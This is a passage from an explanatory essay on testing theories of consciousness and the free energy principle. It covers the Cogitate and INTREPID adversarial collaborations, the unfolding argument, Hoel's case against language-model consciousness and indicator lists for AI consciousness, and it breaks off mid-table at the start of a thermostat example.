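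A network can produce the brain's hexagonal firing patterns while apparently using a different method to track position, so matching pictures is not enough to show a shared mechanism. In the brain, some grid cells fire only while the animal is heading in a particular direction, and these seem to shift the activity as it moves. Ordinary trained networks lack such cells. Cells with striped patterns shift the activity instead, and the network can still path-integrate without its grid cells.

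### Running the checks on a new claim

Suppose a team reports that a chatbot's activity predicts brain recordings of people reading short passages, and concludes that brains and chatbots share predictive processing. The chatbot's best layer explains 3.0% of the variance in the recordings. The numbers in this example are invented, but any such team could run the checks below.

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
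|---|---|---|
| Permutation test: match the chatbot's activity with the wrong passages | 5% of shuffles exceed 0.9% | The match is not an accident of width or noise |
| Untrained network: same design, ten sets of random weights | 1.0% on average | Training matters |
| Simple features: sentence length, position and single-word meanings | 2.4% alone, 3.2% together with the chatbot | The chatbot adds 0.8 points |
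| Settings tried: 40 layers, 3 measures and 7 brain regions | 840 combinations | About 42 would pass a 5% test by chance |

If the team shuffles single sentences in the permutation test, it also destroys the resemblance between neighbouring brain images, and the language-free predictor from Feghhi's study would then pass easily. The team should shuffle whole passages and keep the sentences within each in order. Gröger and colleagues say more generally that grouped data need restricted shuffles.

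Every shuffle also has to repeat the search through all 840 combinations, because the team reported the best one. If the shuffles searched only the winning layer, the 0.9% would be too low. For striking patterns like those in the grid-cell networks, the equivalent is to report how many networks the team trained and what fraction showed the pattern, including networks trained before the team settled on a design.

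The untrained network and the simple features are different checks, so neither can replace the other. Here the trained chatbot explains three times as much as the untrained one, but training also teaches a network what single words mean, which the simple features already include. By the calculation Feghhi and colleagues used, the simple features account for 1 − (3.2 − 2.4)/3.0, or 73%, of what the trained chatbot explains.

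The other 0.8 points may well reflect something that brains and chatbots both do with context. But any network that learned to use context might explain them equally well, so they are not yet evidence for predictive processing. The team could train a second network of the same size on the same text with a different goal, such as judging whether two sentences belong together. If predictive processing accounts for the match, the chatbot should still explain more than this network once both understand the passages equally well.

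## Agreeing on the test in advance and reading a failed prediction

A team testing its own theory can unknowingly choose tests that the theory is likely to pass. Ferrante and colleagues point out that support for a theory of consciousness has often depended on the researchers' methods. Critics, in turn, can refute a version of the theory that nobody holds. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent both problems by having proponents of competing theories agree in advance on the tests and on what each result would mean.

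The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who started adversarial collaboration in 2001, did not expect it to convert the participants. "People don't change their minds," he says in *Adversarial Collaboration*. But he thought everyone else might change theirs, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025). *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They reported more work at the start than usual and more thoughtful debate afterwards, but rarely a clear winner. All of them had finished their projects, so the survey may make the method look better than it is.

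### The Cogitate experiment

The best-known adversarial collaboration on consciousness, Cogitate, tested integrated information theory (IIT) against global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). IIT's proponents expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas at the back of the cortex, while GNWT's proponents think the workspace depends especially on the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Ferrante and colleagues tested these claims about the brain because they considered each theory's mathematical or computational core hard to test directly.

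Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which all four co-wrote, set out the plan before the consortium announced its results. Neutral researchers were supposed to collect and analyse the data, but Ferrante and colleagues list Boly as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients, so the separation was not complete.

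The study had 256 participants. Of these, 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone was shown faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes at three angles, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for a few targets. The pictures were easy to see, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on faint images.

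For fMRI and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to settle their analysis and then ran it on the other two thirds. They had too few patients to do the same with the electrode data.

| Question | IIT's prediction and result | GNWT's prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front. **Passed** | The prefrontal cortex holds it too. **Mixed:** it held the category, but hardly any trace of the angle |
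| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. **Passed** | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears. **Failed:** no second response |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. **Failed** | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects. **Failed** on the agreed measure |

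For the first question, the researchers trained a program to tell faces from objects using brain activity recorded during one task, then tested it on activity from another. With the patients' electrodes, it was over 95% accurate at the back of the brain and about 70% accurate in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. For the angle of a face, accuracy with MEG was about 75% at the back and 35% at the front, compared with 33% for guessing. Even the small improvement over guessing at the front may have come from signals leaking forward from the back.

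IIT passed the second test by a lenient standard. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture stayed on screen, and information about a face's angle faded after half a second, while the face was still in view. GNWT failed more clearly, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses, although 123 responded when a picture appeared. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was able to detect the pattern.

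On the third question, synchrony at the back of the brain lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred only at low frequencies. After the agreed measure supported neither theory, the researchers tried another and found brief prefrontal connections in the time window GNWT predicted. They labelled this result exploratory.

### How each side read the result

Ferrante and colleagues called the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT and the missing second response the most substantial challenge to GNWT. They declined to give an overall verdict and published the proponents' interpretations alongside their own.

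Tononi, Boly and Koch concluded that the results support IIT's overall claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. Recordings alone cannot establish this, because they show where information is but not what would happen if an area were missing. The first prediction was also a weak test of IIT, because many other theories predict visual content at the back of the brain.

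They accepted that the data did not support the prediction about synchrony, but suggested several reasons why it might still be right. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerns, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers had also relaxed the rule for choosing electrodes, which may have let in irrelevant ones, though Ferrante and colleagues say that the stricter rule gave similar results. Small eye movements might have shifted the image onto different cells after half a second, or the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than expected.

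*No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) describes Dehaene's reading of the results. Dehaene took the prefrontal response to a new picture and the exploratory connections as confirming the workspace account. He attributed the failures to electrode coverage and coarse signals, and questioned the assumption, which all parties had made in advance, that people experienced each picture for as long as it was shown. He also said that the experiment could not test IIT's mathematics, but did not say the same about the core of his own theory.

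Chis-Ciure calls this pattern a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which success counts for the whole theory while failure counts only against some detail of the measurement. To stop it, Chis-Ciure proposes that a successful prediction should support only the parts of a theory that its failure would have counted against. Under this rule, if IIT's synchrony prediction had passed, it would have supported the theory's claim about areas at the back of the brain, but not its mathematics.

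The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a rival theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that the experiment tested the theories "in a meaningful way". Lau later helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised both the experiment and IIT.

### Why one failure rarely refutes a theory

To predict an observation, a theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions that connect its central claims to a particular measurement. IIT's prediction about synchrony needed at least three: that cells which jointly support an experience fire in step, that they do so at the expected frequency, and that a dozen electrodes would detect it. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

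Probability theory can show how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory's core and its auxiliary assumptions. Suppose someone gives the core a probability of 0.5 and the auxiliaries 0.6, and the predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if both are right and 0.2 otherwise. If the prediction fails, the probability of the core should fall to 0.32 and that of the auxiliaries to 0.46. A proponent who started with 0.9 for the core should still give it 0.81 but lower the auxiliaries to 0.24, so blaming an auxiliary assumption, such as the accuracy of the measurement, can be reasonable.

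A failed prediction counts more against the core if researchers check the auxiliaries first. Suppose that good controls raise the probability of the auxiliaries from 0.6 to 0.95. The same failure then lowers the probability of the core from 0.5 to 0.14. This is why the missing second response is worse for GNWT than the missing synchrony is for IIT. The recordings had already picked up responses in the prefrontal cortex, but they barely covered the early visual areas.

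Even a careful agreement can leave out details that matter later. According to Chis-Ciure, Cogitate's final table of criteria did not restrict IIT's prediction to any frequency, but the published paper describes the prediction as being about high-frequency "gamma" activity. Nobody can now tell whether sustained synchrony at a low frequency would have counted as a pass.

### INTREPID: active inference among its rivals

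Friston has also submitted active inference to an adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, which tests it against IIT, again represented by Tononi, and neurorepresentationalism, a theory by the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz. Neurorepresentationalism is also a form of predictive processing, but according to Pennartz, consciousness arises when the brain combines information from the senses into a high-level representation, whether or not the person acts. In Friston's theory, what a person consciously sees can change only through active inference, which includes moving the eyes or shifting attention.

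| Experiment | Active inference | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable neurons in mice that are silent anyway | No change in perception | Perception changes | No change in perception |
| Judge distances across the blind spot | Correct on average, but less consistent | Distances seem shorter | Correct, or slightly too short |
| Notice a target that has vanished from awareness | Sooner after an eye movement towards it | Sooner or no difference | Sooner or no difference |

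The blind spot is the patch of each eye where the optic nerve leaves. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) explain that less visual cortex corresponds to this patch, so IIT suggests that people may experience less space there. Their participants compare pairs of dots on either side of the blind spot with pairs elsewhere. Earlier studies found little or no distortion, so a null result would not be very surprising. Neurorepresentationalism also allows a "modest" shrinkage, which the protocol defines by statistical significance. That is a poor definition because the same small effect becomes more significant with more participants.

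*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with the vanishing target, in which a moving pattern can make a stationary dot disappear from awareness while it is still on the screen. In the active condition, people then look towards where they last saw the dot. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves, so their eyes receive the same images. If the dot does not reappear sooner in the active condition, Robinson and colleagues will count this as strong evidence against their theory.

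We would learn less from a success, because both rival theories also allow action to help. The experiment tests whether weaker active inference makes conscious content change more slowly. That is a consequence of the theory's main claim, that conscious content never changes without active inference, but it isn't a test of the claim itself. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to stop all active inference without making a person unconscious, since they count any planned adjustment of attention as active inference. The idea grew out of known effects, such as the fading of images at the edge of vision when the eyes are still, which Parr, Corcoran and colleagues (2019) had already used the theory to explain in *Perceptual awareness and active inference*.

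According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), the theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started. But proponents are more involved in the experiments than they were in Cogitate. University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* lists Jakob Hohwy, who helped develop the active inference account, as leader of the experiment on that account, and Boly as leader of another. A second laboratory repeats each experiment, which should limit the effect of any bias.

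*Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) proposes combining the results by scoring each theory on how probable it made the observed data. Suppose active inference gives a probability of 0.8 to the dot reappearing sooner after an eye movement, and IIT gives it 0.5. That result would favour active inference by 1.6 to 1, while its absence would favour IIT by 2.5 to 1. Suppose also that active inference gives undistorted distances a probability of 0.8, and IIT gives them 0.4. If both results occurred, together they would favour active inference by 3.2 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 76%.

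These numbers are invented, and real ones will be harder to agree on. For the blind-spot experiment, the theorists stated their confidence as "medium" or "high", and somebody has to translate those words into probabilities. Two of the scheme's three inventors also defend one of the competing theories, so it would be better if all sides accepted the translation before seeing any data.

Abbatecola and colleagues expected results by the end of 2025, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

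### Lakatos's test for repairs

If one failure rarely refutes a theory, its proponents could go on repairing it forever. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging the repairs as a series. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate failed predictions.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated that planet's position. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within one degree of it. Le Verrier later explained the drift in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. This repair looked as reasonable as the first when he proposed it, but nobody ever found Vulcan.

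IIT's proposed repairs are at that stage. Moving the predicted synchrony to lower frequencies only partly fits Cogitate's existing data, because the low-frequency synchrony was also brief. The suggestion about eye movements is more promising because it implies that synchrony should last longer when the eyes stay still, which researchers could check in new recordings with more electrodes in the early visual areas. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have planned tests of both theories in monkeys and mice. Chis-Ciure would accept direct support for the changed part of a repaired theory only after such a test, and would leave the original failure on the record.

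### The free energy principle since 2010

Lakatos's test applies to the research programme around the free energy principle (FEP), not to the principle itself. In 2010, Friston presented the FEP as a possible unified theory of the brain. Proponents have since reclassified it as a principle, added expected free energy to active inference and applied active inference to consciousness. After Biehl and colleagues published their counterexamples in 2020, proponents tightened the conditions of the proof and then developed the path-based version.

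Defenders can describe this as a healthy research programme. Lakatos allowed scientists to protect a core from refutation as long as the theories around it made predictions that could fail. Some of these theories did, as in the *Pong* experiment and the successful forecasts of changes in neuron cultures, and INTREPID tests a further prediction.

Critics see the FEP's history as a series of retreats. In their view, calling it a principle protected it from refutation without predicting anything new. The corrections to the proof came in response to counterexamples, and the path-based version implies less about how a system moves than the older one did. When behaviour contradicts a model built on the FEP, researchers can add a prior to account for it, as they did for the dark-room problem.

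The programme has produced some new predictions, so critics go too far if they say it has produced none. But Lakatos also wanted a programme to predict things its rivals did not, and this programme's record there is weak. Hebbian plasticity explains the predicted results in cultured neurons equally well, and a curiosity bonus explains much of the evidence that people seek information. The changes to the principle also contributed little to the successes, because none of those experiments needed the path-based version. So the process theories have made some progress, while work on the principle has mostly repaired its proof. A clear success for active inference in INTREPID would improve this record, though only slightly if the rivals also predicted it.

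### A comparable test on AI models

Suppose a defender of active inference and a sceptic who favours reinforcement learning want to know which theory better describes AI agents. Active inference implies that an agent that likes coins will be too optimistic about finding them, so the two could return to the coin-and-key game and test for that optimism.

They choose a language model whose weights anyone can download and examine. A neutral group uses reinforcement learning to train 60 copies in a text game where each chest is equally likely to contain a coin or a key. The game rewards half the copies for coins and the other half for keys. Before opening a chest, each copy outputs the probability that the chest contains a coin, and the researchers also estimate this forecast from the network's internal activity. The group uses 20 copies to decide how to analyze the data and keeps the other 40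 for the test.

The defender registers a prediction that the copies rewarded for coins will, on average, give coins a probability at least 10 percentage points higher than the copies rewarded for keys do. The sceptic predicts a gap below 5 points. If the standard deviation of forecasts across copies is 5 points, the gap will have a standard error of about 1.6 points, small enough to tell the predictions apart.

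Both also agree on how probable each result is under each theory. If active inference is right, a large gap has a probability of 0.7, an intermediate one 0.2 and a small one 0.1. If the rival is right, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Once the result is known, how much each person must change their mind depends on how confident they were in active inference at the start.

| Gap in forecasts | Defender, starting at 80% | Sceptic, starting at 10% |
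|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 97% | 44% |
| 5 to 10 points | 80% | 10% |
| Below 5 points | 36% | 2% |

The two would still disagree after any result, but readers could check whether they had moved as far as they promised.

The plan should also test the auxiliary assumptions. The neutral group could train a few extra copies to overestimate coins by 10 points. If the measurements did not detect this overestimate, a small gap in the real test would not count against active inference. The copies must also have learned to pursue the prize that earned them rewards. Training might just make a copy more likely to write the word "coin", so every game should use new, arbitrary names for the prizes.

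Finally, both sides should record in advance which claim the result will test. A large gap would support the claim that this kind of training makes models treat preferences as expectations, and a small gap would count against it. Neither result would bear on whether the FEP is true or whether the model is conscious.

Much of this is easier with AI systems than with brains. Researchers can record every unit, whereas Cogitate had 12 electrodes in the areas that mattered most for IIT. They can repeat the training from the same starting point, change one thing at a time, and give identical copies to a second laboratory. Cogitate took seven years from its first meeting to publication, but a team could test a proposed revision to a theory about small models within weeks.

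Some terms of the test are harder to agree on for a language model than for a brain. Neuroscientists broadly agree on what the early visual areas do, but the two sides here would first have to agree on which internal signal counts as a forecast. The defender also has to accept in advance that the theory covers language models, and choose one version of active inference. Otherwise, a failed prediction will only start an argument about scope. Even then, a result for one model may not hold for the next.

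Cheating is also easier when experiments are easy to run. Either side could run the test privately and register a prediction only after seeing the result, which would be very hard in a study with 256 people and three kinds of brain recording. The neutral group could prevent this by keeping the final game secret until both sides have registered their predictions, and by using an unreleased model that the group trained. It would publish the weights along with the results.

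## When the theory's verdict on an AI cannot be checked by behaviour

Researchers can check an AI agent's forecast about a chest by opening the chest, but they have no comparable way to check a theory's implication that the agent is conscious. Scientists usually find out what people experience by asking them. A chatbot, however, learned to write from people who describe their experiences, and its developers can train it to claim or deny having any. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot has a 10% chance of being conscious, and that it would call itself conscious with a probability of 0.9 if it were and 0.8 if it were not. Hearing it do so should raise their estimate to only about 11%.

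Under integrated information theory (IIT), a chatbot's words are not evidence of whether it is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that typical computer architectures are unsuited to consciousness, however much their behaviour resembles ours. It is hard to see what evidence could confirm or refute this conclusion.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues criticise theories that make consciousness depend on causal structure, meaning how a system's parts affect one another. One such theory is IIT, which measures consciousness by Φ (phi), the amount of integrated information. Φ is always zero in a feedforward network, where signals travel only from input to output, but it can be positive in a recurrent network, where signals also loop back.

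A recurrent network can track whether a lamp has flashed an odd or even number of times. At each step, its units combine the new signal with their own previous state. An engineer can "unfold" this network by building a separate copy of the units for each step, with each copy passing its result only to the next. After ten steps, both networks give the same answer. The unfolded one has ten times as many units but no loops, so according to IIT it has no consciousness, while the original may have a little.

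The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, such as recordings of what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward one with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without looking inside them.
4. Researchers cannot treat what they find inside as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to discover which internal processes matter.

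If IIT's defenders accept that the unfolded network could be conscious, IIT is false. If they insist that it is not conscious, Doerig and colleagues say that no experiment can support them and that IIT is therefore outside science.

Doerig and colleagues apply this to a person whose surgeon replaces the brain's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says they enjoy the sound of rain. According to IIT, their experience of sound may have changed or vanished, but nothing they say or do would reveal it. IIT also implies that an engineer could add experience to a feedforward network without changing its output, by inserting a recurrent device with a very high Φ and then adding layers that cancel the device's effect. With the right device, the system could report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it is smelling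 ham.

### How defenders of IIT reply

IIT's proponents already knew that networks with the same behaviour can differ in Φ. Tononi and Koch wrote in *Consciousness* (2014) that there can therefore be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, though behaviour is a good first guide for creatures that evolved. They proposed testing IIT on human brains and then applying it to other systems.

Scientists often extend theories in this way. Astronomers infer what stars are made of from the light that gases emit in laboratories. But evidence from brains supports IIT's verdict on computers only if it also counts against theories with a different verdict. For example, the cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people can lose it and remain conscious. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum is divided into many nearly separate modules. Global neuronal workspace theory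 (GNWT) can explain it equally well, because the cerebellum is not part of the workspace. So this fact does not help us decide whether a computer with a workspace is conscious.

Other defenders reject the fourth premise. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a defence that lets researchers use what they know about a person's internal structure when they compare the person with a black box. *When philosophical nuance matters* adds that the argument describes function very coarsely. If a system's function includes what its parts do, the two lamp-watching networks also differ in function.

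*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) objects that if consciousness can change without affecting anything people say, we cannot trust their reports of it. Yet IIT derives its axioms from what experience is like, which its proponents also know about through such reports. A defender can answer that in an ordinary brain the conscious part causes the report, even if something else could have caused the same words. *IIT 4.0* likewise maintains that conscious beings cause their own actions. The answer is consistent, but whether a report can be trusted then depends on whether IIT is true.

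### The dilemma of Kleiner and Hoel

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) extend the problem to almost every theory of consciousness. Testing a theory means comparing its prediction of what a system experiences, based on data about the system's internal workings, with a separate inference about that experience, usually based on what the system reports. If the two disagree, the theory fails.

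Suppose a theory predicts that a network sees red only when signals loop between two of its layers. A network with the loop and its unfolded twin, which lacks the loop, both report "red". An experimenter who trusts reports will infer that both see red, but the theory predicts that only the first does. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same, then every possible report has a twin like this, with the same report but a different prediction from the theory. Either the theory or the experimenter's way of interpreting reports must then be wrong.

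A theorist could avoid this by basing predictions on whatever the system can report. The theory's predictions would then always agree with what experimenters infer from those reports, so no experiment could refute it. Kleiner and Hoel think this applies to some versions of GNWT, such as Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness simply is global availability in the brain. Other versions can clearly be tested, since Cogitate contradicted one of their predictions about the prefrontal cortex. But a theory that requires a particular response in the prefrontal cortex is open to substitution, because a system without that response could give the same reports.

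Physicists avoid the dilemma when they study temperature because they can predict a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and then check the prediction independently with a thermometer. Nobody has a comparable instrument for experience.

A substitute is a system that gives the same reports as another system but for which the theory predicts a different experience. Ganesh (2020) argues in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that a broad class of functionalist theories has no substitutes. Hoel later replied that a theory is trivial if its predictions have to change whenever the reports do.

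Researchers could also decide to trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel reject this because an octopus that behaved as if it were in pain would then provide no evidence against a theory that implies it feels nothing. A less drastic option is to trust reports to the extent that the process behind them resembles the human one, which would give the octopus some weight and an unfolded network less. The theorem assumes that the same report always supports the same inference, so it would no longer refute the theory of someone who took this option. They would, however, have to say which resemblances matter, and the theories differ on this for AI systems.

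### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses this dilemma to argue that today's language models are not conscious. Erik Hoel helped develop IIT as a doctoral student of Tononi, but the argument does not depend on IIT. It concerns a plain model whose weights no longer change, such as the original GPT-4 without extra software. It relies on these premises:

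- There is a true theory of consciousness that is falsifiable and not trivial.
- A lookup table, which stores a ready-made reply to every possible input, is not conscious. So little happens inside it that a theory calling it conscious could rely only on its inputs and outputs, and would be trivial.
- For any language model with fixed weights, there is a lookup table with the same inputs and outputs. (Hoel gets from one to the other through a network with a single, extremely wide hidden layer.)
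- The evidence that a language model is conscious comes from its inputs and outputs.

Suppose a theory attributes consciousness to a model because it has many layers. A lookup table that writes the same replies has no layers, but anyone who treats the model's replies as evidence of consciousness must treat the table's replies the same way. The theory's prediction about the table is then false. The same problem arises for a theory based on any other feature that the model has and the table lacks. A theory that uses none of these features is trivial. Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory could count the model as conscious, and therefore that it isn't.

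People also have internal workings and outputs, so Hoel needs a reason why the argument does not apply to them, and proposes continual learning. If a woman doesn't know the name of her neighbour's cat and you tell her, she will answer the same question differently afterwards because she has changed. A fixed lookup table cannot change in this way. A chatbot's answer changes only because its software feeds it the whole conversation again before every reply. Given the same transcript tomorrow, it would produce the same probabilities. Hoel argues that a theory based on learning is therefore much harder to refute by substitution, provided that learning accompanies every moment of experience.

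The argument does not rule out machine consciousness in general, or even consciousness in a language model during training. Hoel treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Some theories based on minimising prediction error involve constant updating, and Hoel considers them good candidates.

### Where the argument is open to attack

One objection is that nobody could build the lookup table. The blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, calculates that the small language model Pythia-12B fits into about 40 gigabytes, while its table would need roughly 10^9,641 bytes. A real machine that holds a conversation therefore cannot be a lookup table, and its replies are evidence that something more is going on inside. Hoel answers that a theory has a problem if we can define a machine that would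 refute it, whether or not we could build one, and that other substitutes would also work, including the shortest program that gives the same replies.

The shortest program is small enough, since it can't be longer than the model's own code and weights. But it isn't obviously unconscious, because a short program that converses like a language model might have to work in much the same way, and so could share whatever matters for consciousness. The substitute that almost everyone would call unconscious is impossible to build.

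The first premise is also questionable. In *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, jackmastermind compares consciousness to computation. We have no falsifiable, non-trivial theory of which physical systems really compute, but nobody concludes that language models don't compute. Hoel partly concedes the point, writing that readers who reject the premise can replace "non-conscious system" with a system for which no non-trivial theory of consciousness is available. The conclusion would then be about what science could establish, and a model might be conscious even if science could never establish it.

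The same blogger, writing earlier as jacktlab, objected in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that the proof assumes two philosophical positions are false. Illusionists think there is nothing to explain beyond why people say they are conscious, and interactionist dualists think a non-physical mind has measurable effects on the brain. Hoel replied that both positions are extreme and would also imply that language models are not conscious. The blogger disputes the implication for dualism, arguing that a non-physical mind could in principle affect a computer too.

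Hoel's exemption for learning has a more serious problem. To show that a theory based on learning is not trivial, Hoel points to latent learning, in which a system changes internally before the change shows in its behaviour. Two systems can then behave identically while only one is learning, so the theory makes different predictions about them. But making different predictions about systems that behave identically is what was supposed to refute the other theories. Hoel could reply that latent learning eventually affects behaviour, so a longer test would distinguish the two systems.

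A longer test would expose a fixed table, but not a machine that keeps a record of everything it has been told and looks up a reply to the entire record. Hoel says that if the record is outside the machine, the machine has different inputs from a person and is not a proper substitute, and that if the record is inside, the machine learns. By that rule, a chatbot would become a learner if we counted its transcript as part of it. Hoel speculates that the relevant kind of learning might not involve reading and writing a separate memory, which would exclude the transcript. He admits that the paper does not rule out every substitute for a learning system.

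A reader of Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, asked whether people with Alzheimer's disease would stop being conscious if they learned less than a language model does within a conversation. Hoel answered that the model isn't really learning, because its weights stay the same, and that people underestimate what it would mean for learning to stop entirely. This suggests a test on people. If someone stopped learning for a minute, without even the smallest lasting change in any synapse, and still described what they were seeing, that would count against Hoel's proposal. No current method can confirm that learning has stopped so completely.

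### The dispute over pseudoscience

In September 2023, a few months after Cogitate's first results, the signatories of the open letter that Hakwan Lau helped write called IIT pseudoscience. They complained that news reports had presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, although the experiment had tested only predictions about brain areas. They also worried that IIT could influence decisions about coma patients, embryos and AI. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* describes another complaint by the critics, that IIT implies a grid of connected logic gates could be conscious even while inactive.

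*Nature Neuroscience* published an exchange about this in 2025. Critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the theory accounts for experience in objective, testable terms, and that the attack came from a rival paradigm that starts from what the brain does instead of experience. In a third article, Àlex Gómez-Marín and Anil Seth urged the field to move beyond labels such as "unscientific".

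The two sides mean different things by "testable". The critics want an experiment that could refute the claim that consciousness, in whatever system it occurs, is integrated information. The proponents require only that IIT make predictions about human brains that could fail, and they then extend the theory to other systems by inference.

Proponents of IIT can point to a method it inspired, in which doctors stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. Kearney reports that the method has helped predict which patients who cannot communicate will recover. Doerig and colleagues argue that brains may integrate more information when awake simply because doing so is useful, so such a measure could work even if consciousness is something other than integrated information.

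The INTREPID experiment on silent neurons in mice tests an idea closer to the core of IIT. Of the three theories, only IIT predicts that disabling these neurons will matter, because it counts what neurons could have done as well as what they do. A clear null result would count against this idea, from which IIT also derives its claim about inactive logic gates. So "untestable even in principle" is too strong for IIT as a whole, but it may be right about the verdict on computers. The recent review *Illuminating consciousness* likewise describes IIT as empirically grounded, with some claims contested as unfalsifiable.

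### Lists of indicators

In 2023, a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long tried to assess AI systems without choosing one theory of consciousness. They worked out what each of several scientific theories would require of a computer program, which gave them 14 indicators.

| Source | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | 2 | Loops in the modules that process input |
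| Global workspace theory | 4 | A workspace with limited capacity |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | A mechanism that tells reliable perceptions from noise |
| Attention schema theory | 1 | A model of the system's own attention |
| Predictive processing | 1 | Predictive coding in the modules that process input |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | Learning from feedback which outputs achieve its goals |

Butlin, Long and their co-authors concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators. In their revised version, published in 2025, they treat the indicators as evidence that raises or lowers confidence that a system is conscious, and they allow future theories to add to the list.

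Most of the indicators concern how a system works, so a chatbot cannot acquire them just by imitating people who talk about their feelings. Researchers can also test for some of them, as He and Wu did by swapping messages in a model's workspace. People who disagree about which theory is right can all use a result like that, because each can work out what it implies on their own view.

But the list of indicators cannot be better supported than the theories behind it. Butlin, Long and their co-authors assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. They left out IIT because it denies this. Suppose someone gives the assumption a probability of 0.5 and, if it is true, gives workspace theory a probability of 0.3. Even a perfect demonstration that a model has all four workspace indicators would support, through that theory,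 a probability of only 0.15 that the model is conscious. More careful study of the model will not raise this figure, because the remaining doubt is about the assumption and the theory.

The substitution problem also remains. Hoel points out that a lookup table could replace the Perceiver, a network that some researchers believe meets the requirements of workspace theory, without changing its outputs. The table would have none of the workspace indicators. Anyone who treats those indicators as evidence has therefore already decided that internal structure matters, as defenders of IIT do when they reject the fourth premise of the unfolding argument.

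Adding up the indicators would also be misleading. One system might have one of the two recurrent processing indicators, three of the four for workspace theory and three of the four for higher-order theories. It would have seven indicators in total but would not fully meet the requirements of any of these theories. Another might have only the four workspace indicators. If workspace theory is true and those four are sufficient, the second system is conscious and the first is not, although the first has the higher score. An assessment should therefore give a separate result for each theory and state how confident the assessors are in that theory.

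## Judging whether the theory helps with alignment work

A false theory can be useful. For example, sailors can find their position by pretending that the stars sit on a sphere around the Earth. A theory is useful for alignment if it changes something in the work. Researchers may answer a question faster, find a mechanism in a network that they would otherwise have missed, build a system that works better, or reverse a decision, such as whether to release a model. To judge whether the theory helped, we have to compare the result with what the same people would have done in the same time without it. A researcher's feeling that agents now make more sense does not by itself show that the theory helped.

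### Four questions about a thermostat

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes proposes a quiz about a thermostat that controls a heater. The questions are what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, if two thermostats control the heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, and if the heater can switch on only once an hour. He expects the quiz to be easy for people who think of the system as a feedback controller and hard for people who think of it as active inference.

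Suppose the room warms by 4 degrees an hour when the heater is on and cools by 2 degrees an hour when it is off. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees, except where the table gives other settings.

| Change | What the room does |
|---|---|
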